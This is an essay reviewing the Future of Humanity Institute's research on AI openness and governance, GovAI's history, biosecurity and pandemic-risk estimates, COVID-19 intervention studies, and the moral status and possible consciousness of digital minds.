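When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders presented openness as a protection against misuse. Elon Musk argued that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate. Two years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined what would happen if developers published their code and ideas as they worked.

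He expected openness to bring mostly benefits in the short run. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so publishing it lets more people use it. The effect on the pace of research is harder to predict. A rule that forced every company to publish might reduce investment, because companies would find it harder to profit from their discoveries. A single laboratory that chose to publish would probably speed up progress, partly because other researchers could build on its work. Openness also helps laboratories hire, since talented researchers want to show what they can do.

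The long run worried him more. If everybody has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, and the race gets closer. Making an advanced AI safe might take six months of extra work after everything else is finished, or the safe version might run a hundred times slower. A project with a long lead could accept either handicap, but in a close race, doing so would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

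Openness can also reduce some risks. Outsiders can look for dangers in published systems, which may be especially useful because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom was less convinced that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, because if developers all built on the same published code, their systems might share the same flaw.

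He therefore judged each kind of openness separately:

| What developers share | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Beneficial now, but risky close to superintelligence |
| Safety techniques | Good, as long as they don't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals and plans for governance | Generally good, because they build trust |

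The first row suggests starting open and closing later, but Bostrom noted that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI is an example, since it now keeps the code of its leading models private. As in *Astronomical Waste*, his conclusion also depends on whose interests count. If openness brings superintelligence sooner, it looks better to somebody who cares mainly about people alive today.

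### A name and an agenda

These papers came from researchers who mostly worked on other things. Dafoe had led a small group on the global politics of AI at Yale since 2016, and in 2017 he joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. Sandberg explains that FHI's staff had realised a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to get developers and governments to use it. The early team included Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Carrick Flynn and Baobao Zhang. In 2018 the programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

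*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out what the new field should study. Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects to develop, within 6 to 24 months, superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or AI research itself. The laboratory doesn't know which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. The field's job was to work out in advance what the laboratory, governments and everyone else should do.

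He named four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- **Lasting tyranny.** Lie detectors, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance could let leaders stop depending on public support.
- **War between great powers.** A country might attack because it feared that a rival's AI was about to make the rival unbeatable, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
- **Misaligned AI.** A race would make this more likely, because safety takes time and money.
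- **Erosion of values.** Even without a disaster, competition could push everybody to give up what they care about in order to keep up.

Dafoe divided the research into three parts and compared them to planning a city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what it takes to make it safe, much as a city planner needs to know the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers what companies, governments and the public want, and how their conflicts could hurt them all, as conflicts between developers and residents can in a city. *Ideal governance* covers the institutions people would build if they could agree, which correspond to the city's master plan.

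The agenda is mostly a long list of questions, which Dafoe deliberately didn't rank. That made it more useful for recruiting than for deciding what to do. It concentrates on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized those risks. His imaginary laboratory seems much less far-fetched now that AI companies use AI for a growing share of their own research.

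### What the early work found

The programme's best-known early report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), was largely about how criminals and hostile states could use AI. It followed a workshop in Oxford the year before and had 26 authors, from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. The report argued that AI would make attacks cheaper and better targeted, and would make new kinds possible. For example, a fraudster who has to research each victim by hand can write only a few convincing emails a day, while a program could write thousands. The report called on AI researchers to think about misuse before publishing.

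The general warning was right. Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, wrote in early 2026 that the previous year had brought increasingly notable examples of AI in both cyberattacks and cyberdefence. But Brundage and colleagues mostly described possibilities without giving dates and probabilities, so nobody can score the report as a set of forecasts. Specialists who did give dates have tended to set them too late. In a project GovAI took part in, experts estimated when language models would reach certain abilities relevant to biological weapons, and the models had already reached some that the experts hadn't expected until after 2030.

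Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) addressed the fear that China was about to overtake the United States. Ding, who reads Chinese policy documents in the original, built an index of each country's AI potential from its hardware, data, research and companies. The United States scored 33 out of 100 and China 17, with China ahead only on data. Sandberg credits the report with correcting several common misconceptions. Such corrections mattered because, in the race model, a leader that wrongly thinks its rival is close will take unnecessary risks. However, Ding's scores describe 2018, and Garfinkel notes that people still argue about how American and Chinese companies compare.

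In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues made a more concrete proposal, the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. For example, a company might promise half of its profits above 1% of world output. If world output were $100 trillion and the company made $1.5 trillion in a year, it would give away $250 billion. The promise costs little to make while such profits are unlikely. It could also reduce enmity, because a rival's victory is easier to accept if everybody gets a share. But it would be hard to enforce, since a company that rich might be powerful enough to break its word. No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause, although GovAI's researchers still publish on how countries could share the benefits of AI.

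Structured transparency is an attempt to share information for one purpose without giving it away for others. A sniffer dog at an airport does this when it detects explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. Andrew Trask, Garfinkel, Dafoe and two co-authors argued in 2020 that new methods in cryptography could make this possible for data. This would help with the problem, raised by both the race model and Bostrom's paper, that knowing how capable a rival's AI is can make developers hurry. If an inspector could confirm that a company had taken the agreed precautions without learning how capable its AI was, rivals could be reassured without getting the information that makes them hurry. Structured transparency is still mainly a research idea, and no international agreement on AI relies on it.

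Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi also studied a precedent, the United States' proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control. They found that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. Dafoe and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere also wrote about how AI systems could learn to cooperate with each other and with people. According to GovAI, this work led to a new $15 million foundation for research on the subject.

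### Why GovAI left Oxford

Sandberg writes that GovAI left to escape the restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more specific cause. DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, Oxford wouldn't let him hold it alongside his university post, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on that post.

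The two explanations are compatible. GovAI's staff had already thought about setting up a non-profit because it would involve much less administration, and most of the group's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The faculty's rules had already made leaving attractive, and Dafoe's job offer forced a decision. The announcement of the departure didn't mention the hiring freeze, but that is weak evidence that the freeze didn't matter, because a departing organisation has good reason to be polite about its host.

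After leaving FHI, GovAI at first stayed in the same building. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its fiscal sponsor, providing the legal and financial structure GovAI didn't yet have. Garfinkel became acting director while still leading FHI's own AI governance team. Dafoe became president and went to run DeepMind's team on long-term strategy and governance.

GovAI reported that leaving gave it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design. By the end of its first year it had raised $3.8 million. FHI had far more than that from Open Philanthropy but couldn't spend much of it, so the freedom to hire probably mattered more to GovAI than the money.

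### GovAI in 2025 and 2026

GovAI moved its main office to London in April 2025. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of that year, up from about 30 at the start, and spent $11.9 million, almost twice as much as in 2024. It plans to enlarge its research team by another 25–50% in 2026 and open an office in Washington.

GovAI's research has become more practical than Dafoe's agenda. One project estimated how much AI might add to the risk of bioterrorism. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. The reviewers reached similar median estimates but were very uncertain. In another project, AI tools made law students 34–140% more productive on most of the legal tasks in the trial.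 Its staff also study export policy, the cost of data centres and ways to trace an AI agent's actions back to the person who instructed it.

GovAI's role in policy is easier to document than its influence. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. He was directly involved in writing rules for the most capable models, though many other people also worked on the code. GovAI has also lent staff to the British government and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it advises AI companies on their safety policies.

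GovAI's training may matter as much as its research. Its main fellowship lasts three months and received 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly double the year before. GovAI gives two counts of that year's fellows, 81 and 74. About 60% of fellows are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after they finish. Recent fellows have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. It is unclear from these figures how many would have found such jobs anyway, and a programme choosing from so many applicants should expect its graduates to do well.

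Jade Leung, a member of the original team, holds the most senior government post. As of November 2025, she was the British prime minister's adviser on AI and the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. She also co-wrote the windfall clause proposal.

### Is the field too close to AI companies?

Some readers of the 2021 announcement were alarmed. One pointed out that a DeepMind employee was helping to lead GovAI, which proposed to study regulation, and that strict regulation could lower the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. The critic also recommended an interview about research comparing technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.

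GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, that no single sector would have a majority on its board, and that staff with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the decision. It added that its policy work had rarely taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. This last point is a strange defence, because a group afraid of offending companies would also avoid taking a position.

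GovAI's later record is a better answer to the critics. Dafoe became an adviser rather than a co-leader, and he isn't on the current board. None of its five members works for an AI company, and two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In 2021 GovAI said on its website that it didn't accept money from private companies. Companies probably wouldn't have funded all of its researchers' proposals since then, which include a British regulator for advanced AI, outside checks on whether companies keep their safety promises, and closer government supervision of developers.

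A ban on corporate money leaves two problems. It doesn't cover donors who have invested in AI companies, such as Jaan Tallinn, a GovAI funder who was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. It also doesn't address researchers' job prospects. A young researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be gentle with the company, and conflict-of-interest rules seldom cover jobs that nobody has offered yet.

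FHI's researchers had close ties to AI companies from the beginning. Bostrom thanked three founders of DeepMind for comments on his openness paper, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote the report on malicious use. These contacts gave FHI's researchers information that outsiders lacked and an audience inside the companies they were writing about. They are also a good reason for governments to fund some AI governance research themselves, and to hire some of the researchers from outside this circle.

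## What did the biosecurity group contribute?

FHI's biosecurity researchers argued that governments should spend more on preventing the worst possible pandemics, and they studied when scientists should hold back dangerous findings. During COVID-19, FHI also contributed to a well-known study comparing government measures against the virus. The study found that closing schools and limiting gatherings worked well, but later studies suggest that some of its estimates were too high. The group had good access to British officials and to diplomats, though it is hard to trace government decisions to its advice.

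The group's members included Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Piers Millett, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson. They worried most about engineered pandemics, which Ord rates in *The Precipice* as more than 300 times as great a risk as natural ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie explain why in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). Very deadly diseases often spread less well, so evolution is unlikely to produce one that is as bad as possible in every respect, but people might do so deliberately. In most years of the last century, at least one state had a bioweapons programme. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted biological weapons to cause human extinction, but lacked the ability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that extinction is still unlikely, because a disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome both rare genetic resistance and medical treatment.

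### How much is prevention worth?

They estimated the risk of extinction in three ways:

- They took two medians from the survey at FHI's 2008 conference, using the 2% for engineered pandemics as the high estimate and the 0.05% for natural ones as the low estimate.
- They started from an official-style risk assessment of American research on potential pandemic viruses, which put the chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. Then they guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
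- They extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes a chemical or biological attack about three times rarer. If that pattern continued all the way up, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed one attack a year, and that one in ten of those enormous attacks would lead to extinction.

They then considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, and assumed that this would reduce the risk of extinction by a hundredth. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another 1.6 million years with ten billion people, extinction would mean the loss of about 10^16 years of life. With a 2% risk of extinction, the spending would save an average of 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01, or two trillion, life-years, at 12.5 cents each.

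| Method | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year | Cost per life-year, discounting the future at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

The highest estimate of the risk is 12,500 times the lowest. Even so, every figure in the third column is far below the cost of saving a life-year from smaller biological attacks, which is at least $250,000. That result depends on counting future generations. With discounting, only the survey estimate gives a cost below $100,000 per life-year, a common limit for health spending in rich countries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that, under the other two methods, ordinary healthcare would be a better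 use of the money.

Their comparison leaves out the most obvious benefit of better health systems, fewer natural pandemics. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people. If one such pandemic happens each century and the spending prevents a fifth of the deaths, the same formula gives about $500 per life-year without counting anyone beyond this century. The case for the spending therefore doesn't depend on longtermism, although longtermists would favour preparing for diseases designed to defeat ordinary medicine.

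### Who is most likely to cause a disaster?

In *Who should we fear more*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the danger comes mainly from many weak actors or a few powerful ones. They treated an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and concluded that a powerful actor is the more likely cause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack takes ten steps and an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each. The amateur will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A state laboratory with a 95% chance at each step will succeed about 60% of the time, making it as dangerous as about 600 equally determined amateurs. With only three steps, it would be as dangerous as about seven amateurs. Keeping the chain long is therefore a good way to limit the danger from amateurs, but it does much less to stop states.

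Accidents are another possible cause. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. The worst was in 1977, when people almost certainly reintroduced an old strain of flu, perhaps through a vaccine trial, and it infected millions. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed more than a hundred people.

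The list includes deliberate attacks, missing specimens and exposures that infected nobody, so Sandberg's description of it as a record of escapes from laboratories isn't quite right. It also has some mistakes, such as classing smallpox as bacterial. But Manheim and Lewis are surely right that the true number of incidents is higher. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of their 71 cases, and most of the known incidents are American, partly because people there can request official records. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the list, since it doesn't show how much research took place.

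The anthrax letters of 2001 caused the only bioterrorism deaths on the list, and American investigators blamed the letters on a government biodefence researcher. Manheim and Lewis suggest that governments might reduce the risk by training fewer people to grow such organisms. That would also leave fewer experts available in an outbreak, so the choice is harder than they make it sound.

### When true information is dangerous

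An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classified many kinds, three of which matter especially in biology. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many public facts is worth pursuing.

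Warning about a weapon can make others interested in it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that Japan concluded biological weapons must be useful when other countries publicly renounced them in the Geneva Protocol. American concern about bioterrorism likewise prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

But secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't stop. They withheld its genetic sequence so that terrorists couldn't use it, but this also kept the sequence from most of the researchers who could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the toxin, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. They would have found the mistake sooner if the sequence had been public. Since this toxin would have been hard to use for mass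 killing, Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure may have been better.

They see a stronger case for secrecy in a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers found that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, because somebody might try the same with smallpox. Publication showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs, but the worst case was a threat to civilisation, so the reasons for publishing needed to be much stronger.

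Whether to publish also depends on who the likely attackers are. A few sophisticated states would probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it does little extra harm and may help defenders. If the danger comes from many amateurs, publishing even an easy discovery could give them something they would never have found on their own. Researchers can also publish only part of their work, for example by vetting who gets access to the details.

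Lewis and colleagues want people to weigh these questions before an experiment begins. In 2011 an American advisory board considered two studies of modified bird flu only after the scientists had submitted them to journals. The board at first advised against publishing them in full. A long public dispute followed, and the journals published both in 2012. Attackers can learn from such disputes which work experts find most alarming.

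Scientists are badly placed to decide alone whether to publish a hazardous finding, because their careers depend on publishing and because the unilateralist's curse applies whenever several teams could publish the same finding. Lewis and colleagues propose making the decision part of how institutions govern research, but they don't say who should have the final word. This is a serious gap, since their advice requires difficult judgements on which reasonable people will disagree.

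Specialists have adopted the term. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) uses it when advising people who find a weakness in safety screening not to demonstrate it by making something dangerous. A World Health Organization framework also counts dual-use information as one of three kinds of biological risk, according to *Unmet Expectations* (2025). The framework is weaker evidence of FHI's influence, because biologists had been arguing about dual-use research since at least the mousepox paper.

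### Which COVID-19 measures worked?

In early 2020, the biosecurity team noticed the new coronavirus and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which produced analysis for officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Its website also had a calculator for comparing combinations of measures.

The calculator used results from *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020). Sören Mindermann had earlier worked with Armstrong on inferring human preferences. FHI was one of nineteen affiliations listed on the paper, so it deserves only part of the credit.

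If every country had introduced the same measures on the same day, nobody could have separated their effects. Countries didn't, so Brauner and colleagues compared 41 of them between January and May 2020. Two researchers independently recorded when each country introduced each measure. A statistical model then worked backwards from cases and deaths to estimate new infections, and from those the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Finally, it estimated how much *R* fell with each measure:

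| Measure | Reduction in *R* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% |

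The model multiplies the effects together. Without any measures, *R* averaged 3.3. Closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would bring it to 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or 0.97. An epidemic shrinks when *R* is below 1, so some countries might have controlled their epidemics without ordering everyone to stay at home.

Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 different conditions, and the broad pattern held. But people also changed their behaviour voluntarily as the news got worse, often just as governments acted, so the model's estimates could include the effect of these voluntary changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19*, tested for this problem using data from 500 American counties. Brauner's model estimated that closing schools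 there reduced *R* by 67%. Liu and colleagues then compared counties that had changed a measure with counties that hadn't, over the same days, so that any change in behaviour common to both would cancel out. They found no statistically significant effect from closing schools. Stay-at-home orders reduced *R* by 7% or 17%, depending on the version of the method, which is consistent with Brauner's 13%.

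Results from the United States can't show exactly how far off the estimates for 41 countries were. Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, reanalysed Brauner's data with a similar model and found generally smaller effects, but ranked the measures in much the same order. I trust the ranking more than the percentages, and the estimated effect of school closures least.

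Many of the same researchers studied Europe's second wave, using data from 114 regions in seven countries, in Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*. They allowed for other changes in transmission over time. Closing schools and universities now reduced *R* by only 7%, compared with 35% for closing businesses. Sharma and colleagues think schools had become safer through testing, ventilation and smaller groups, and that the first closures may have worked partly by showing people how serious the situation was. Their estimates predicted the third wave better than the earlier ones did, so a government using the earlier 38% figure in 2021 would probably have expected too much from closing schools.

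Sandberg writes that Brauner's paper became one of the ten most referenced in the history of *Science*. If he means citations, this is almost certainly wrong. The journal's most cited papers, such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 paper on biases in judgement and the 2004 paper that introduced graphene, have tens of thousands of citations, many times more than Brauner's.

### From papers to policy

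The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie pointed out in 2017 that three people ran its support unit on less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. They argued that even hiring many more staff would cost little compared with improving health systems. Snyder-Beattie represented FHI at the Convention's meeting in Geneva that December. This shows that FHI had access to the diplomats, but not that it changed what they agreed.

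Lewis, Dafoe and others also argued in 2020 for better ways to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Better tracing could deter the powerful actors in Sandberg and Nelson's model, since a state has more to lose from exposure than a suicidal cult does.

In Britain, Lewis and Nelson spoke to Parliament, and in a 2020 paper they proposed a national institute for biological security. They and Millett then joined Ord and researchers from other organisations in writing *Future Proof* (2021), on how the country could prepare for extreme risks. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. The government published a new Biological Security Strategy in 2023 and guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA the next year. Both fit what FHI's researchers wanted, but Britain might well have adopted them without FHI, because many other experts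 had asked for similar measures and COVID-19 had made the need for them clear.

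## What did FHI say about the moral status of digital minds?

FHI's researchers argued that a mind running on a computer could matter morally as much as a human being. Such a digital mind could be an AI or an emulated brain, and it has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The researchers also warned that if digital minds were easy to copy, equal votes and equal shares of wealth could become unworkable. Most of the argument relies on the claim that a computer can be conscious, which many philosophers accept but nobody has proved. In 2023 an FHI philosopher co-led a study that found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing AI systems.

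### Does running a mind twice double the experience?

Suppose a conscious program is in severe pain, and somebody starts an identical copy on a second computer. There may now be twice as much pain, or there may be the same pain with a spare set of hardware. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He gives three main arguments for Duplication:

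- **Ethics.** Under Unification, torturing somebody would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom thought quite likely, every possible brain state exists somewhere, so nobody could ever cause any pain.
- **Evidence.** Astronomers find that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few unlucky astronomers will measure 3.1 degrees by mistake. We can trust our own figure because correct measurements are far more common than mistaken ones. Under Unification each possible experience would exist only once, so correct measurements would be no more common than mistaken ones.
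- **Intuition.** Your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a state that a brain in another galaxy had already been in.

In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor named Bruno called the ethical argument "wishful thinking". It would be awful if nobody could affect how much pain exists, but that doesn't make it false. Bostrom partly answers this by saying that the question gets some of its meaning from its implications for ethics and evidence. I find the argument about evidence more convincing, because anyone who trusts science in an infinite universe needs some account of why measurements are informative. Duplication also doesn't solve the problem of infinite ethics, since one more person in pain doesn't increase an infinite total.

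Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. An engineer slides an insulating sheet down the middle of every wire and component, then moves the two halves apart. The second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because that is when the halves become able to compute independently. But the engineer could use leaky insulation that sometimes lets signals through. It seems arbitrary to pick one degree of leakiness at which a whole new experience appears, so Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences can be a fraction.

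The same reasoning applies to a single unreliable computer. Suppose each part follows its rule only 99% of the time, but by luck the program runs without a mistake. Perfectly reliable parts would produce one experience and completely random parts would produce none, so a machine in between might produce 0.85 of one. If the experience were pain, it would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. This is hard to accept, because it means two computers could go through exactly the same steps and contain different amounts of pain because of mistakes that one of them might have made but didn't.

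### Two principles

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed two principles for beings that have the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

- **Substrate.** If they differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- **Ontogeny.** If they differ only in how they came to exist, they have the same moral status.

The principles are probably older than FHI. Both appear in Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, which he wrote in 2001 and revised in 2005. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare discrimination by substrate to discrimination by skin colour. To support the second principle, they point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other.

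Equal status doesn't always mean equal treatment. Parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, and the creators of a digital mind might have similar duties to it. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by philosophers outside FHI, goes further and concludes that we would probably owe more to AIs with human-like minds than to human strangers.

Digital minds also raise questions that the two principles can't settle. Suppose an emulated person who runs a thousand times faster than a human is sentenced to four years in prison. Four calendar years would feel like 4,000 years, while four years of the prisoner's experience would take about 35 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest counting time as the prisoner experiences it, but they don't argue for this. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, later took up the question at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

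### Could a computer be conscious?

Some philosophers and scientists think consciousness depends on biology, or at least on features that ordinary computers lack. John Searle imagined surgeons replacing a patient's brain with silicon chips, piece by piece. In his example, the patient might go blind while hearing their own voice say they could see a red object. Others tie consciousness to a body that keeps itself alive. On one such view, described in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), a conscious machine would have to organise and maintain itself. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), the theory implies that current feedforward networks, in which signals travel only one way, have minimal consciousness.

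These views are consistent with the substrate principle, which applies only when two beings have the same conscious experience. But they contradict a stronger claim in Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), that silicon could support consciousness if it ran the right computations. In support, Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who also imagined replacing neurons with chips and argued that experience could hardly fade during the process. If it did, a perfectly rational person would insist that colours looked vivid when they had become dull.

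Bostrom had weakened this argument in 2006. He argued that if experience can shrink in quantity without changing in quality, it could fade while every colour still looked just as vivid, and the person would be right to say so. He added that Chalmers's conclusion might still be right for other reasons. FHI's researchers therefore had a respectable position on machine consciousness, but the main arguments for it came from outside the institute.

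### Beings with stronger claims than ours

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could eventually build such beings. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" if its moral status is higher than a human's. They concentrate on super-beneficiaries because it is controversial whether anything could have a higher status than people. Their nine routes to one include:

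- **Copying.** If a mind and all its copies duplicate themselves once a day, there will be over a million of them after twenty days.
- **Cheap living.** If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.
- **Intense pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution therefore had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, but designers could make them equal.
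- **Easily satisfied wishes.** A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist.

The first two matter on almost any theory of well-being, but the last two matter only on some. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that copying gives a group a large claim without making any member a super-beneficiary. That is correct, but numbers alone are enough to cause the political problem. Suppose a country of 50 million people pays out $1 trillion a year as a basic income, or $20,000 each. If five billion digital minds qualify too, everybody gets about $198. The digital minds would also have 99% of the votes, so they could rewrite property law.

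Shulman and Bostrom compare several responses:

| View | What it implies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total well-being | Give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if humanity dies out | Many moral theories deny that anyone must give up so much |
| We have duties only to those who already exist | Don't create super-beneficiaries if they would harm us | It gives no reason to protect future generations from climate change, and no way out once super-beneficiaries exist |
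| People may favour their own kind | Humans keep special rights | People have defended racial oppression in similar ways |
| People may favour those close to them | Humans come before remote digital minds | An AI colleague may be closer to us than a stranger abroad |

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it could be at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Humanity's share would be 410,000 of the 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg thought antimatter probes could reach. The compromise should appeal to anyone who is unsure which moral theory is right.

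A tiny minority would still need a way to hold on to its share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the bargain. Jürgen Habermas's objection to choosing a child's genes seems to apply here, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral option. This is a good reply, though it could also excuse someone who designs contented servants.

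For votes, they ask what rules we would accept if humans could clone themselves overnight, much as digital minds could be copied. A country would surely stop the candidate with the most clones from winning every election, perhaps by making each person share one vote with their clones. It could apply the same rule to digital minds.

### Practical proposals

*Propositions* turns these ideas into a long list of tentative claims. Bostrom and Shulman say that current methods of training AI would be extremely unethical if anyone used them on humans, and that it isn't obvious whether existing systems are conscious. They suggest that AI developers:

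- store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, perhaps for 0.1% of the cost of running them, so that people could compensate any AIs they had to restrict for safety;
- appoint somebody to represent the interests of digital minds, at least in the largest organisations;
- change one real system for the sake of its welfare, to set a precedent.

Bostrom and Shulman would require consent from any AI capable of giving it, but they don't think consent is enough, because a developer could build a mind that agrees to be miserable. They also want society to be able to monitor private computers, since an owner could torture a digital mind in secret. Such monitoring would bring many of the dangers of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, so they propose a digital inspector that reports whether a crime is taking place and then erases its memory of everything else. They thought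 it was too early to call for government regulation.

### How to look for consciousness

None of this shows whether any particular AI is conscious. Asking it is unreliable, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. At Bostrom's suggestion, Patrick Butlin of FHI and Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety, who had also worked at FHI, tried another approach. With 17 co-authors, most of them at other universities, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew up 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of human consciousness and from work on agency and embodiment:

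| Source | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | 2 | Signals loop back through the parts that process input |
| Global workspace theory | 4 | Specialised parts share a small workspace, and all of them can use what is in it |
| Higher-order theories | 4 | The system monitors which of its perceptions are reliable |
| Attention schema theory | 1 | The system has a model of its own attention and uses it to control that attention |
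| Predictive processing | 1 | The parts that process input work by predicting it |
| Agency and embodiment | 2 | The system learns from feedback how to pursue its goals |

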